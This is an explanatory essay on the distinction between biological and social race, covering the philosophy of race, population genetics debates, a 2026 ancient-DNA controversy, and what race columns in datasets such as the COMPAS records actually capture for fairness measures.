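# Biological race and social race: what the distinction means for classifying people in datasets and decision systems

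## What do "biological race" and "social race" mean?

Race is a way of dividing humanity into a small number of groups by appearance and ancestry. According to the older notion, biological race, these groups are discrete, and each has an inherited biological nature that explains how its members look and behave. Scientists and philosophers have rejected this view. Most scholars now hold that a race is a social group, or "social race", which exists because a society sorts people by their looks and supposed ancestry and treats them accordingly.

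Datasets usually have a single column for race, and its heading does not show whether it means biological or social race. For example, the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, sorted defendants into black, white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American, and used "Other" in 343 of the cases that the news organisation ProPublica examined. ProPublica relied on these labels when it tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for racial bias. The result started one of the best-known debates about fairness in machine learning. Benthall (2018) complains in *Racial categories in machine learning* that the participants largely ignored how the sheriff's office had arrived at its labels. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) reports that ProPublica's Jeff Larson did not know how the office had arrived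 at them.

In that record, "Black" could describe the man's skin, where his ancestors came from, or his standing in Florida society. It could also be an officer's impression of him, which is ascription (someone or something else assigns the race), or his own answer to a question, which is self-identification. These may not match, so nobody can tell what would count as a mistake in the column until someone specifies which of them it should record.

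### The historical concept

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* gives five criteria for the concept as people have historically used it:

1. Races have some biological foundation, whether Aristotelian essences or modern genes.
2. This foundation produces discrete groups: all the members of a race, and nobody else, share a certain set of biological characteristics.
3. Parents pass the foundation on to their children, so an observer can tell a person's race from their ancestry.
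4. Genealogy traces each race to a geographic origin, typically Africa, Europe, Asia or the Americas.
5. The foundation shows itself mainly in physical traits such as skin colour, eye shape, hair texture and bone structure, and perhaps also in behaviour, such as intelligence or delinquency.

If all this were true, the race column would work much like a column for blood group. It would record a fact about the man's body that was fixed at birth and the same in every country, and a laboratory could correct the sheriff's office's entry if it was wrong.

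The French traveller François Bernier made the first important statement of the concept in 1684, when he divided humanity into "four or five species or races". His first race included most of Europe, North Africa, Persia, much of India and, after some hesitation, the Indigenous peoples of the Americas. Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, who based his divisions on skulls, counted four varieties of mankind in 1775 and five by 1781. In 1795 he coined the term "Caucasian", partly because of the supposed beauty of the Georgians. The concept began to decline in the early twentieth century, when the anthropologist Franz Boas showed that the American-born children of immigrants tended to have larger crania than their European-born parents. A supposedly fixed mark of race had changed within a generation, which Boas attributed to nourishment. Ashley Montagu went further and used genetics to argue that the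 visible traits associated with race are crude bundles of many separate genetic changes, and that two people can have the same trait through different genetic histories. UNESCO's 1950 statement, which Montagu helped to draft, described race as more a myth than a biological phenomenon for practical social purposes, though it still allowed three broad physical divisions of mankind. The American Association of Physical Anthropologists did not publish a similar document until 1996.

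A minority of philosophers, the racial population naturalists, still think that some biological populations should be called "races", but they too have given up the idea that races have essences or sharp boundaries, or can be ranked.

### What "socially constructed" means

To call race socially constructed is to say that human practices created it and that those practices could have been different. Money is the standard comparison, since a twenty-dollar note has its value because people and institutions accept it, not because of what it is made of, and they could have used shells or cigarettes instead. Money is still real, and a tenant who has none can lose their flat. Hanna and colleagues make the same point about race, which has material effects even though historical events, political power and colonial conquest created its categories. Hochman (2017) writes in *In Defense of the Metaphysics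 of Race* that "social reality is no less real than biological reality".

Although race is socially constructed, a person has very little say over their own race because other people assign it on sight, just as one person cannot change what a banknote is worth. On this point, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts race with ethnicity, which rests on shared culture, language, religion or claimed kinship. A white American with Irish ancestors can decide whether to identify as Irish but has little choice about being white.

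The comparison with money is imperfect because people readily recognize that money is a convention, whereas social race has mostly worked through the belief that it is natural. Haslanger (2019), in *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race*, gives a closer example. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature because they could not reason well enough to run their own lives. No one is a slave by nature, but many people have been slaves, since a slave is someone owned by another person under the laws or customs of the time. Correcting the misunderstanding of what a slave is did not mean that there were no slaves.

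The strongest evidence that social practice creates racial categories is how much the rules for assigning them differ from place to place. The United States has relied on a rule of hypodescent, which gives a child of parents of different races the lower-ranked race. Haslanger notes that in Hawaii before statehood, such children counted as full members of both groups. In parts of Latin America, classification also depends on schooling and wealth, and a person who rises in social status is classified as whiter. Even within the United States the rule is applied unevenly, since someone with one-eighth Asian ancestry may now count as white with an Asian "heritage". The philosopher Michael Root observes that a person whom Americans classify as Black would probably not be considered Black in Brazil. So if the man from Broward County flew to São Paulo, the race in his record might no longer be correct,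 even though his body and ancestry would be the same.

American courts once had to apply such rules. From 1790 the law had opened naturalisation to free white persons. In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled against Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". In 1923 it ruled against Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Amritsar, holding that he was not white even though he counted as Caucasian. Benthall cites both cases in a history of how Asian Americans became a racial category. Together, the rulings are hard to read as findings of biology.

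### Whether races exist, and whether a record of one can be correct

Most philosophers do not think race is biological, but they disagree about whether it is social or unreal. PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of philosophers, show 63% accepting or leaning towards the view that race is social, 19% towards "biological" and 15% towards "unreal", among 1,649 who answered and could pick more than one option. When asked what to do with race categories, 40% of the 944 who answered favoured eliminating them, 32% revising them and 8% preserving them. Many of those who think race is socially real would apparently still eliminate the categories.

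The sceptics hold that there are no races of any kind. Kwame Anthony Appiah and Naomi Zack both argued this in the 1990s. They reasoned that, given its history, the word "race" can only refer to a group whose members alone share biologically significant genetic features. Only a group that had married almost entirely within itself for a long time could meet this condition. Appiah offers the Amish as a possible case and Zack offers Irish Protestants, but nobody calls either group a race. The groups that everybody calls races, such as African Americans, whites and Asians, do not meet the condition. Appiah and Zack therefore concluded that we should stop using the word.

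For this sort of sceptic, "Black" in the man's record is false if the column is meant to give his race. The entry is like the word "witch" in the record of an old trial. No woman was ever a witch, but the record may accurately report what the court decided, and historians have good reason to keep it.

Appiah later softened the view and granted that races exist as social identities, though he held that these identities rest on a mistaken belief in biology. A racial label works as an identity only when people ascribe it to others, identify with it themselves, and treat one another differently because of it. This matters for record-keeping because a single cell can hold only one of the three. An officer may ascribe "Black" to a man who thinks of himself first as Haitian, and a landlord who hears his name on the telephone may treat him as a member of a third group.

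Haslanger thinks that scepticism about race discards too many explanations. If nobody has a race, then every explanation that mentions race, whether of school results or of health, rests on an illusion, and the sceptic has to replace them all. The obvious replacement is to cite false beliefs about race, but Haslanger doubts that these are what keeps racial inequality going now. School funding depends on property taxes, housing is segregated, and correcting what people believe about human biology would not correct either. The history of science also shows that people can completely change their minds about what a thing is while still talking about the same thing. Hippocrates believed that an excess of black bile caused cancer, but he was still treating cancer.

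Sceptics can answer that "racialised group" would do the same explanatory work without the old associations, which is the term that Hochman prefers. That seems a fair answer as far as it goes, and it narrows the disagreement a good deal, because Haslanger's own definition is a definition of a racialised group. A group is racialised in a social context, she proposes, if its members are all and only the people who meet three conditions:

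1. Others observe or imagine them to have certain bodily features, and people in that context presume those features to be evidence of ancestry in a certain region or regions.
2. Having these features, or seeming to, marks them under the prevailing ideology as suited to certain social positions. The positions are in fact subordinate or privileged, and the marking motivates and justifies their being in them.
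3. Meeting the first two conditions plays a part, or would play a part, in their systematic subordination or privilege in that context.

This is political constructivism because the definition includes the hierarchy. On this account, Martin Luther King Jr. was Black because Americans marked him as having recent African ancestry and that marking placed him low in the social order of the United States. The word "would" in the third condition extends the definition to people who have never been subject to the American hierarchy, such as a Nigerian who has never left Nigeria.

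On Haslanger's account, the man's record can be correct, but its correctness depends on his position in a society, so a laboratory cannot check it and his own answer does not settle it. The entry also needs a place and a date, which the column leaves out. Haslanger limits her definition to the contemporary United States and says that for Brazil she would have to rewrite the second condition to include education and wealth. She also suggests that Americans may now be re-racialising people of apparent Arab descent, who used to count as white. If so, a correct entry can go out of date without any change in the person. An officer who looks at a man and types "Black" records how society marks him and also takes part in that marking.

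Americans would ordinarily say that someone with African ancestry whom everybody takes for white is Black and passing, but this person does not seem to meet the definition's first condition for being Black. Haslanger acknowledges that in ordinary practice facts about ancestry confirm or overturn a racial designation, but the three conditions refer only to what people observe, imagine and presume.

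Other constructivists object that if hierarchy is part of what a race is, an equal society would have no races. Jeffers, in *Cultural Constructionism*, argues that the political account misses the significance of culture. He grants that unequal power created the races, but he denies that power is the most important thing about them today and thinks they could survive without it, since people placed together in a race have made ways of life that they value for their own sake. "There is also joy in blackness", he writes. Haslanger replies that shared culture belongs to smaller groups or to later ones. Hmong, Japanese, Khmer and Korean people do not share a form of life, and they became "Asian" because Americans treated them alike. If Asian Americans now have something of a common culture, they built it afterwards.

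Haslanger's political account is more convincing for a category like "Asian", but Jeffers's cultural account is strong for "Black" in the United States. Most records would have the same entry under either account, but the entry would serve different purposes. On the political account, it shows a person's place in a hierarchy and would have no purpose if the hierarchy disappeared. On the cultural account, it also places the person in a community, which is a reason to give weight to what they call themselves.

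Michael Hardimon thinks that people have used the word "race" for four different concepts. *Rethinking Race*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of Hardimon's book of the same name, defines each concept in a sentence, and the definitions lead to four different conclusions about the same record.

| Concept | What a race is | Can "Black" be correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Racialist race | A group whose members differ from others in essence, in mind as well as body, with some groups better than others | No, because no such groups exist |
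| Minimalist race | A group with distinctive visible traits that result from its geographical ancestry | Yes, with borderline cases |
| Populationist race | A group descended from its own founding population | Yes, but as a claim about descent that an officer cannot see |
| Socialrace | A social group that people mistake for a racialist race | Yes, if his society places him in that group |

The racialist concept of race is the same as biological race, and socialrace, which Hardimon writes as one word, is close to social race. In *The concept of socialrace*, Hardimon (2014) distinguishes three uses of the term: the group, the social position the group occupies, and the whole system of such positions. A race column in a dataset records the group but leaves out the positions and the system, which are what constructivists mostly care about.

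The minimalist concept is the contentious one. Social constructionists normally hold that biological races do not exist and that socially constructed races do. Hardimon (2022), in *Why Social Constructionists Should Embrace Minimalist Race*, wants them to relax the first claim. A minimalist race is a group that differs from other groups in its patterns of visible physical features, has members who share an ancestry peculiar to the group, and originates from a distinctive geographic location. The concept involves no essences, no ranking and no explanation of behaviour. Hardimon thinks some groups obviously fit this definition, and quotes Appiah, a sceptic, conceding that groups of roughly this description exist.

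Even if Hardimon is right, his account gives little support for treating the race column as a biological measurement. Minimalist races have blurry boundaries, and their number depends on how finely one divides people. They can also nest, so Han and Japanese might be two races within a larger East Asian one. Hardimon's list, which he does not claim is complete, includes Western Eurasians, sub-Saharan Africans, East Asians, Amerindians and, very likely, Aboriginal Australians. It does not include "Hispanic", one of the values the Broward sheriff's office used. His three conditions for being a race apply to groups, and they leave open how to classify a person of mixed descent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Diamond-Hunter goes further and argues that, on the account of populations he examines, individual people do not have races at all, whether or not races are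 populations.

The philosopher Ron Mallon thinks much of this dispute is about the word "race". In his view, sceptics, constructivists and population naturalists largely accept the same biological, social and psychological facts but use "race" for different ones. Hochman replies that a dispute about words can still be substantive and worth having. The Broward record seems to support both views. People could agree on everything that happened between the man and the officer and still disagree about whether the entry was true, until someone wrote down what the column was meant to hold.

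According to one influential view, recording race is itself a political act. The sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant use "racial project" for any effort to distribute resources along racial lines that also interprets or explains what racial identities mean. Hanna and colleagues count operationalising race, or turning the idea into a recorded variable with a fixed list of values, as a racial project.

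### Labels, classifiers and measures of fairness

A label is a value that someone attaches to a record and that a program treats as correct. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled records how to label new ones. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, that is covered by a law against unequal treatment or by a fairness test for it. A proxy is a variable that stands in for race, either because it carries racial information into a system or because an analyst uses it in place of missing race data. COMPAS, for instance, did not take race as an input but used other personal information correlated with race.

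Group fairness measures compare a system's decisions or errors across groups. In the usual notation, *A* is the protected attribute, *Y* is what actually happened, and *Ŷ* is what the system predicted. Benthall gives two common measures, here for two groups, 0 and 1. Demographic parity requires that the system give a positive prediction equally often in both:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

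Equality of opportunity looks only at people for whom the outcome really was positive, and requires that the system recognise them equally often:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome whom the system wrongly predicted to be positive, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). Analysts calculate it separately for each group. "Positive" only means that the value is 1. In lending, that may be a loan, so a name like "equality of opportunity" makes sense there. In criminal justice, it is usually a prediction that someone will reoffend, so a person can lose their liberty because of a false positive. ProPublica called COMPAS biased because its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants.

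All of these formulas take *A* as given, so someone has to sort people into group 0 and group 1 before calculating anything. Benthall observes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how this sorting happens.

Suppose a tool flags people as likely to be rearrested, and each group has 100 members.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 50, of whom the tool flagged 40 | 30, of whom the tool flagged 24 |
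| Not rearrested | 50, of whom the tool flagged 20 | 70, of whom the tool flagged 14 |
| Share flagged overall | 60% | 38% |
| Share flagged among those rearrested | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 20% |

The tool satisfies equality of opportunity exactly, but it fails demographic parity by 22 percentage points. Among people who stay out of trouble, it is twice as likely to wrongly flag those in group 0 as those in group 1.

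## Does genetics support dividing people into races?

Geneticists have found no set of characteristics that a laboratory could use to check the race in the Broward County man's record. If biological race existed, such a check would be possible. However, a laboratory can often tell from DNA which part of the world someone's recent ancestors came from. Much of the argument about race in genetics is over how both findings can be true, and whether the ability to infer ancestry is a reason to keep the word "race".

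### Lewontin's calculation and Edwards's reply

In *The Apportionment of Human Diversity* (1972), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin asked how much of human genetic variation lies between races. DNA sequences were not yet available in any quantity, so he used 17 markers, mostly blood groups and proteins that come in several inherited versions. He took published figures on how common each version was in populations around the world, and sorted the populations into seven races of the kind anthropologists then recognised, such as Caucasians, Africans and Amerinds.

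Lewontin measured the diversity of each marker at three levels: within single populations, within each race with its populations pooled, and in all of humanity pooled. Pooling groups adds diversity only if the groups differ, so the increase at each step shows how much they differ. On average, single populations contained 85.4% of the total diversity. Differences between populations of the same race added 8.3%, and differences between races added the last 6.3%. Lewontin concluded that racial classification had "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance" and that nobody could justify continuing it.

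Later studies with far more data have produced similar figures, putting the share of human genetic variation within populations at roughly 80 to 95%, according to *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026), an essay on the website Anthropology.net. The method could have given a different answer. Lewontin had earlier used a similar one on a species of fruit fly and found much more variation between regions than between individual flies, which he took as a reasonable basis for speaking of races in that species.

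The statistician and geneticist A. W. F. Edwards accepted Lewontin's numbers but rejected his conclusion, which he called "Lewontin's fallacy" in a 2003 paper. Lewontin had looked at one genetic marker at a time and averaged the results. Edwards pointed out that the information separating populations is "hidden in the correlation structure of the data", so finding it requires looking at many markers together.

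A small example shows how this works. Take two groups of equal size, and a locus (a position in the genome) where some people have a certain variant and others do not. The variant has a frequency of 0.3 in group A and 0.7 in group B, so its frequency overall is 0.5. The variance of a yes-or-no characteristic with frequency *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), and each group's frequency lies 0.2 from the overall one:

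Total variance = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Variance between groups = 0.2² = 0.04

Share between groups = 0.04 / 0.25 = 16%

The other 84% is variation among people in the same group. Anyone who guesses B for people with the variant at this locus and A for people without it will be wrong 30% of the time.

Now take 21 independent loci with these same frequencies, and assign a person to B if they have the variant at 11 or more. Members of A have it at 6.3 loci on average and members of B at 14.7. A member of A goes to the wrong group only by having an unusually large number of variants:

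P(error) = Σ C(21, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(21−*k*), summed from *k* = 11 to 21, ≈ 0.026

By symmetry the error is the same for B, so the count misplaces about 3% of people.

| Loci counted | People misplaced | Between-group share of variance at each locus | Between-group share of variance in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 22% | 16% | 36% |
| 21 | 3% | 16% | 80% |
| 101 | Under 0.01% | 16% | 95% |

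Lewontin asked about the third column, which stays the same however many loci are included, while Edwards asked about the second. When the loci are added up, the small differences between the groups accumulate and the individual variation partly cancels out. The example favors Edwards, since 16% is well above Lewontin's 6.3%, but with smaller differences he just needs more loci. With frequencies of 0.375 and 0.625, the share of variation between groups is 6.25%, and a count over 21 loci misplaces 12% of people, compared with fewer than 1% over 101 loci.

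How often two people from different races are more alike genetically than two from the same race depends on how many loci one compares, though people sometimes take Lewontin's result to mean that it happens often. With the 21 loci in the example, a pair from different groups matches at more loci than a pair from the same group about 11% of the time. When David Witherspoon and colleagues compared a handful of loci in real data in 2007, two people from different continents were more alike than two from the same continent about a third of the time. With many thousands of loci and geographically distant populations, this almost never happened.

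Edwards was right that group membership can be detectable even when only a small share of genetic variation lies between groups. Lewontin was also right that knowing someone's group reveals little about which variant they have at any particular locus. His percentages alone do not establish his conclusion about taxonomy. Successfully sorting people into groups does not establish the opposite conclusion either, because it does not show that the groups are natural divisions.

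If the variants in the example become steadily more common from west to east, and A and B are the people at the two ends, then someone from the midpoint has a 0.5 chance of carrying the variant at each locus. The count is as likely to put this person in A as in B, and adding more loci will not help. A geneticist who sampled only the two ends would sort people almost perfectly and could easily miss that there was no boundary between them. Predicting a race label accurately, whether from DNA or from X-rays, shows only that the data contain something correlated with the label.

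### Who decides how many clusters there are?

Both calculations used groups that someone had defined beforehand. Noah Rosenberg and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Genetic Structure of Human Populations* (2002), which analysed 377 loci in 1,056 people from 52 populations. They used a program called STRUCTURE, which was given no information about where anyone came from. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, *K*. The program then looks for the *K* sets of variant frequencies that best account for the data and estimates what fraction of each person's genome comes from each cluster, so one person can belong partly to several.

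Differences among people within the same population made up 93 to 95% of the variation, much as Lewontin would have expected. But with *K* set to 5, the clusters roughly matched Africa, East Asia, Oceania, the Americas, and a single region covering Europe, the Middle East, and Central and South Asia. These clusters look quite like Blumenbach's five varieties. In *Against the New Metaphysics of Race*, Ludwig (2015) lists Edwards among the writers who have taken "race" to refer to them.

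The analyst chose to use five clusters, however. The philosopher Philip Kitcher notes that using four gives African, European, Asian and Amerindian groups, and using two leaves only the African and Amerindian ones. With six, the extra cluster was the Kalash, a community in north-western Pakistan. The Kalash are not conventionally counted as a race alongside Africans and East Asians. They formed their own cluster because their population is small and isolated, which lets the frequencies of genetic variants drift far by chance. Such drift is also part of the reason populations on different continents differ genetically.

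Rosenberg and colleagues warned that their sampling had probably made the clusters sharper, because they had sampled groups from particular populations rather than individuals spread evenly across the map. Most of the differences they detected came from gradual changes in allele frequency across regions. In 2004, David Serre and Svante Pääbo argued that more even sampling produces gradients rather than discrete clusters. Rosenberg and colleagues replied in 2005 with an analysis of 993 markers. They agreed that genetic distance mostly grows with geographic distance, but they also found small jumps across barriers such as oceans, the Himalayas and the Sahara, which a smooth gradient would not produce. They added that their clusters were not evidence for any particular concept of biological race.

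That reply seems right about the clusters. Human genetic variation has some structure beyond a smooth gradient, but the jumps are small, and the distribution of most variants follows them only weakly. In 2020, Arjun Biddanda, Daniel Rice and John Novembre examined about 92 million variants and found that a variant common in one region of the world is usually common in every region.

Africa fits the idea of continental races especially poorly. People lived there long before a small part of the population left and settled the other continents, so Africans have the most genetic diversity. In 2002, Ning Yu and colleagues compared 50 stretches of DNA in ten Africans, ten Europeans and ten Asians. Two Africans differed on average at about 1.15 positions per thousand, compared with 0.96 for an African and a European or Asian. The category "African" or "Black" therefore includes people who can differ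 more from one another than some of them do from people on other continents. A clustering program can still place them in a single continental group.

### Ancestry is not race

A commercial DNA test that reports 80% West African and 20% European ancestry relies on the kind of accumulated differences that Edwards described. Strictly, genetic ancestry is the set of lines of descent through which a person inherited DNA. It goes back through thousands of ancestors, is a matter of degree, and does not divide into a fixed number of kinds. The test result depends on which present-day people the company uses for comparison and how far back it aims to look. Tattersall and DeSalle (2018), in *Race Is Not a Genomic Phenomenon*, call the distinction between ancestry and race subtle but important.

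The same test could show that much of the recent ancestry of the man from Broward County was West African. To classify him as "Black", someone would still need a social rule, such as hypodescent, for how much of that ancestry is enough.

The groups that geneticists find depend on the period they study. In a 2018 newspaper essay quoted in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence* (Turkheimer, 2026), the Harvard geneticist David Reich wrote that "whites" are a mixture of four populations that lived 10,000 years ago and were as different from one another as Europeans and East Asians are today. A geneticist studying people alive then could have found clusters, but none of them would have matched the category "white."

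The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine applied this distinction in *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023). The report recommends that researchers not use race as a proxy for genetic variation or assign people genetic ancestry labels based on their race, even if that race is self-reported. It also warns against treating groups as uniform, sharply separate or unchanging. For most genetic studies, it favors describing people by genetic similarity, a measure of how closely they resemble one another or a stated reference sample genetically. Where the environment may matter, it recommends measuring the relevant exposures directly instead of using a population label as a proxy.

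The report leaves some room for race in studies of health disparities, where the way society treats people may be part of what researchers want to explain. This fits the social account of race well, since researchers studying whether discrimination harms health would learn little from DNA tests about who has experienced it. Race labels are a poor substitute for genetic testing when researchers need to know which variant a patient has, and medical formulas that adjusted results by race had to rely on a similar substitution.

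### The case for races as populations

Racial population naturalists accept nearly all of this and still think some human populations deserve to be called races. Their best argument is that critics hold races to a stricter standard than species. Kitcher observes that no genetic feature separates one species of mosquito or mushroom from another, yet biologists still distinguish species, mainly by reproductive isolation, which is a matter of degree and sometimes breaks down. If vague boundaries do not count against species, it is hard to see why vague boundaries alone should count against races.

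Naturalists disagree about which populations to choose. For Robin Andreasen, a race is a sequence of breeding populations that descend from a common origin, like a branch on a family tree. Isolation created these branches during human evolution, and more recent intermarriage may already have ended them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the number of branches ranges from nine to one, depending on how far back one cuts the tree, and that the branches put north-east Asians closer to Europeans than to south-east Asians. Andreasen answers that ordinary racial categories are odd too, since the US census's Asian category once excluded Indians and now excludes Pacific Islanders. But these exclusions make the census categories look social, and do little to show that her branches are what people mean by race.

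Kitcher suggested that laws and customs against intermarriage might have isolated African Americans enough to make them a biological population. On his account, this race would be both biologically real and socially constructed, which seems coherent. It would include descendants of Africans enslaved in the United States but not Black Africans. A recent immigrant from Nigeria would therefore belong to a different race from the man in the Broward record, although an officer would probably record both as "Black".

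Quayshawn Spencer argues that one of the main things Americans mean by "race" is the government's official classification, which is set by the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and had five races in the standard he discusses. Population genetics has identified five continental populations, and he thinks the OMB's races correspond to them. He counts something as biologically real if successful biology uses it, so he concludes that these races are biologically real.

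Spencer's argument depends on the match between the OMB's categories and the genetic clusters, which is not very good in South Asia. Rosenberg's five clusters put South Asians with Europeans and Middle Easterners, while the OMB counts people from India as Asian. The OMB also revised its standard in 2024 to have seven categories, adding "Middle Eastern or North African" and "Hispanic or Latino", but no discovery about continental populations prompted the change. Spencer can still say that the older categories corresponded to real populations, but the match gives little support to treating the OMB's categories as biological if the office can undo it by revising a form.

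The philosopher David Ludwig argues that the evidence cannot settle which definition of race is correct. The definitions that he and the encyclopedia discuss give very different numbers of races for the same species. Antirealists have their own strict definition, which Hochman takes from the study of other animals. Biologists often recognise subspecies when F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of a species' genetic variation that lies between its subpopulations, reaches 0.25. It was 0.16 in the two-group example above, and estimates for humans range from about 0.05 to 0.15.

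| What counts as a race | How many human races there are |
|---|---|
| A genetic cluster when *K* is 5 | Five |
| A finer genetic cluster, as Armand Leroi proposes | 10, 100 or perhaps 1,000, with Basques among them |
| A branch of the human family tree, as Andreasen proposes | Between one and nine |
| A subspecies with an F<sub>ST</sub> of at least 0.25 | None |

People who defend genetic clusters or branches as races compare "race" with "tiger", a word that still referred to tigers after biologists corrected people's beliefs about them. Opponents compare it with "unicorn". Renaissance collectors displayed narwhal tusks as "unicorn horns", but nobody concludes that unicorns exist and are narwhals. Ludwig thinks neither comparison quite fits race. Genetic clusters do reflect shared geographic ancestry, so they have more to do with race than narwhals have to do with unicorns, but accepting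 them as races means giving up more beliefs about race than anyone gave up about tigers.

Whether to divide people into races might instead depend on how useful the categories are. The philosopher Ian Hacking points out that an African American who needs a bone marrow transplant is more likely to find a match among African American donors, and he defends recruiting donors on that basis. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts worries that racial categories in medicine support ideas of biological hierarchy. Hacking's example seems a good reason to recruit donors from many backgrounds, but hospitals still have to test the tissue because a donor and patient of the same race may not match.

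None of these arguments revives the idea that a person's race explains how they behave.

### The 2026 dispute over ancient DNA

Some writers do want to bring that idea back, and in 2026 they found encouragement in a study from Reich's laboratory. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed the genomes of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the neighbouring Near East, together with 6,438 modern ones. They studied natural selection over roughly the past 10,000 years, looking for genetic variants that had become more or less common because they affected survival or reproduction.

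Variant frequencies also change when people move. If farmers carrying a variant migrate into a region, it becomes more common there without any selection. The team therefore measured how closely each person was related to every other, and tested whether the date when someone lived still helped to predict their variants after accounting for relatedness. They found 479 places in the genome with a better than 99% probability of selection, and estimated that the true number was in the thousands. But selection in a consistent direction accounted for only about 2% of all the change in variant frequencies.

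They also looked at polygenic scores. Researchers calculate these by adding up many variants associated with a trait in living people, weighting each by the strength of its association. Over 10,000 years, the score that predicts intelligence test results today rose by about 0.74 of a standard deviation, mostly before 2,000 years ago. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63, and the score for household income by 1.12.

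Scores like these have misled geneticists before. The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* recounts how earlier evidence of selection on height turned out in 2019 to come entirely or almost entirely from population stratification, meaning ancestry differences that researchers had failed to correct for. Akbari and colleagues tested for the same mistake. The height score showed an enormous trend before they corrected for ancestry and no significant trend afterwards, but the schooling trend remained after the correction. It also appeared when they used associations measured in East Asians and, more weakly, when they used associations from comparisons within families. These checks make it reasonable to accept that selection affected some of the variants now associated with schooling.

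It is unclear what ancient people gained from those variants. Household income did not exist in the Neolithic, so the rise in that score cannot mean that selection favoured high earners. According to the paper, none of the three traits could have been measured in the preliterate societies where most of the selection happened. Many of the variants behind them are also associated with a lower risk of traits related to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism, or on something else that nobody has measured. The team could not separate the cognitive part of the schooling signal from the rest, and found no signal for brain volume. In Iceland, selection has lowered the schooling score over the past century.

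Others drew much larger conclusions from the study. Nine days after the team posted an early version in 2024, Emil Kirkegaard wrote in the magazine *Aporia* that "the hunter-gatherers were apparently much duller than the farmers". Quillette (2026) presented the published study as challenging the assumption that differences between populations are mostly superficial, and called its implications "explosive". In *The Strange, Secret, Open Triumph of Race Science*, Hanania used the study to support hereditarianism, the view that genes explain a good part of the differences in average test scores between racial groups.

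Kirkegaard uses a modern test score to draw conclusions about the abilities of people nobody can test. The hereditarian conclusion goes even further beyond the evidence, because the study tracked change over time within West Eurasia and did not compare races. The team also used East Asian genetic associations, but applied them to the same ancient West Eurasians and did not measure selection in East Asia. The Debrief quotes Reich asking to what extent similar patterns will appear in East Asia, East Africa or the Americas. If they do, the scores may have risen in several regions at once, and the study would give no reason to expect a difference between those regions.

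Even a comparison of average polygenic scores between continents would not be enough to support the hereditarian claim. A polygenic score predicts less well in populations unlike the one in which researchers developed it, so a gap between two averages may partly reflect errors in the score. The genetic associations used to build the score can also reflect family circumstances, not only effects on a person's own biology. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* argues that the controls geneticists have developed for these problems directly undermine the hereditarian claim.

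The psychologist Eric Turkheimer makes a more basic objection, that Hanania has no research method for telling which differences between groups are genetic. Turkheimer describes Hanania's argument as an appeal to what anyone can see by looking at people. But people in San Francisco and Mobile behave differently, as do people in North Korea and the Dominican Republic, and nobody thinks all of these differences are genetic.

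In 2018 Reich criticised academics for "implausibly denying the possibility of average genetic differences among human populations", but he was harsher on writers who claimed without evidence to know that those differences matched racist stereotypes. Turkheimer thinks "genetic differences" is unclear here, because populations plainly differ in both DNA and behaviour, and the open question is whether the differences in DNA explain the differences in behaviour.

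Finding such an average difference would not support the idea of biological race. In the example with 21 loci, the two groups differed at every locus, yet each variant was present in both. An average difference in a trait would describe two groups that someone had already chosen to compare, and it would not show where one race ends and the next begins.

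## What does the race column in a dataset record?

Each entry in a race column records someone's decision about how to classify a person, because no laboratory test can determine race. The entry's meaning depends on who made the decision, which options they had and why they wanted the information. Much of this is unknown for the COMPAS data.

ProPublica obtained its data from the Broward County Sheriff's Office through a public records request. One of the files it analysed covers 6,172 defendants: 3,175 African-American, 2,103 Caucasian, 509 Hispanic, 31 Asian, 11 Native American and 343 Other. The Other group is about eight times as large as the Asian and Native American groups combined. ProPublica described the sheriff's labels as "black" and "white", so someone apparently changed them to "African-American" and "Caucasian". Broward has large Haitian and Jamaican communities, and many of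 their members would call themselves Black but not African-American.

Hanna and colleagues compared the sheriff's list with the US census's and found them nearly identical, except that the sheriff had no category for Pacific Islanders and treated "Hispanic" as a race. They suspect that the list is based on a 1977 federal directive. That seems likely, because the directive grouped Pacific Islanders with Asians and allowed agencies to use a single list that included "Hispanic" alongside the races. A Black man born in Cuba could report both his race and his Hispanic origin on a census form with two questions, but Broward's single list meant that somebody had to choose one for him.

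Police forces may ask the person their race, copy it from other state records or let an officer judge by sight, and it is unclear which method produced a given entry. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin, told Hanna and colleagues that one person's race can change from record to record within a single jurisdiction. Police forms usually list race with height and eye colour, as part of a physical description to help officers recognise someone. An officer's judgement by sight may be good enough for that purpose but a poor guide to how the person would describe themselves.

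### How the official list changed

The federal list that Broward seems to have copied was one of many versions. This table draws on *Counting Race* (Tian, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) and Pew Research Center's *The changing categories the U.S. census has used to measure race*.

| Census | What the form or its instructions did |
|---|---|
| 1790 | Divided people into free white males, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves |
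| 1850 | Introduced "black" and "mulatto" |
| 1860 | Introduced "Indian" for American Indians |
| 1870 | Introduced "Chinese" |
| 1890 | Added "quadroon" and "octoroon" |
| 1930 | Counted anyone with any "Negro blood" as Negro, and "Mexican" as a race for the only time |
| 1960 | Let people fill in the form themselves |
| 1980 | Asked everyone about Hispanic origin in a separate question |
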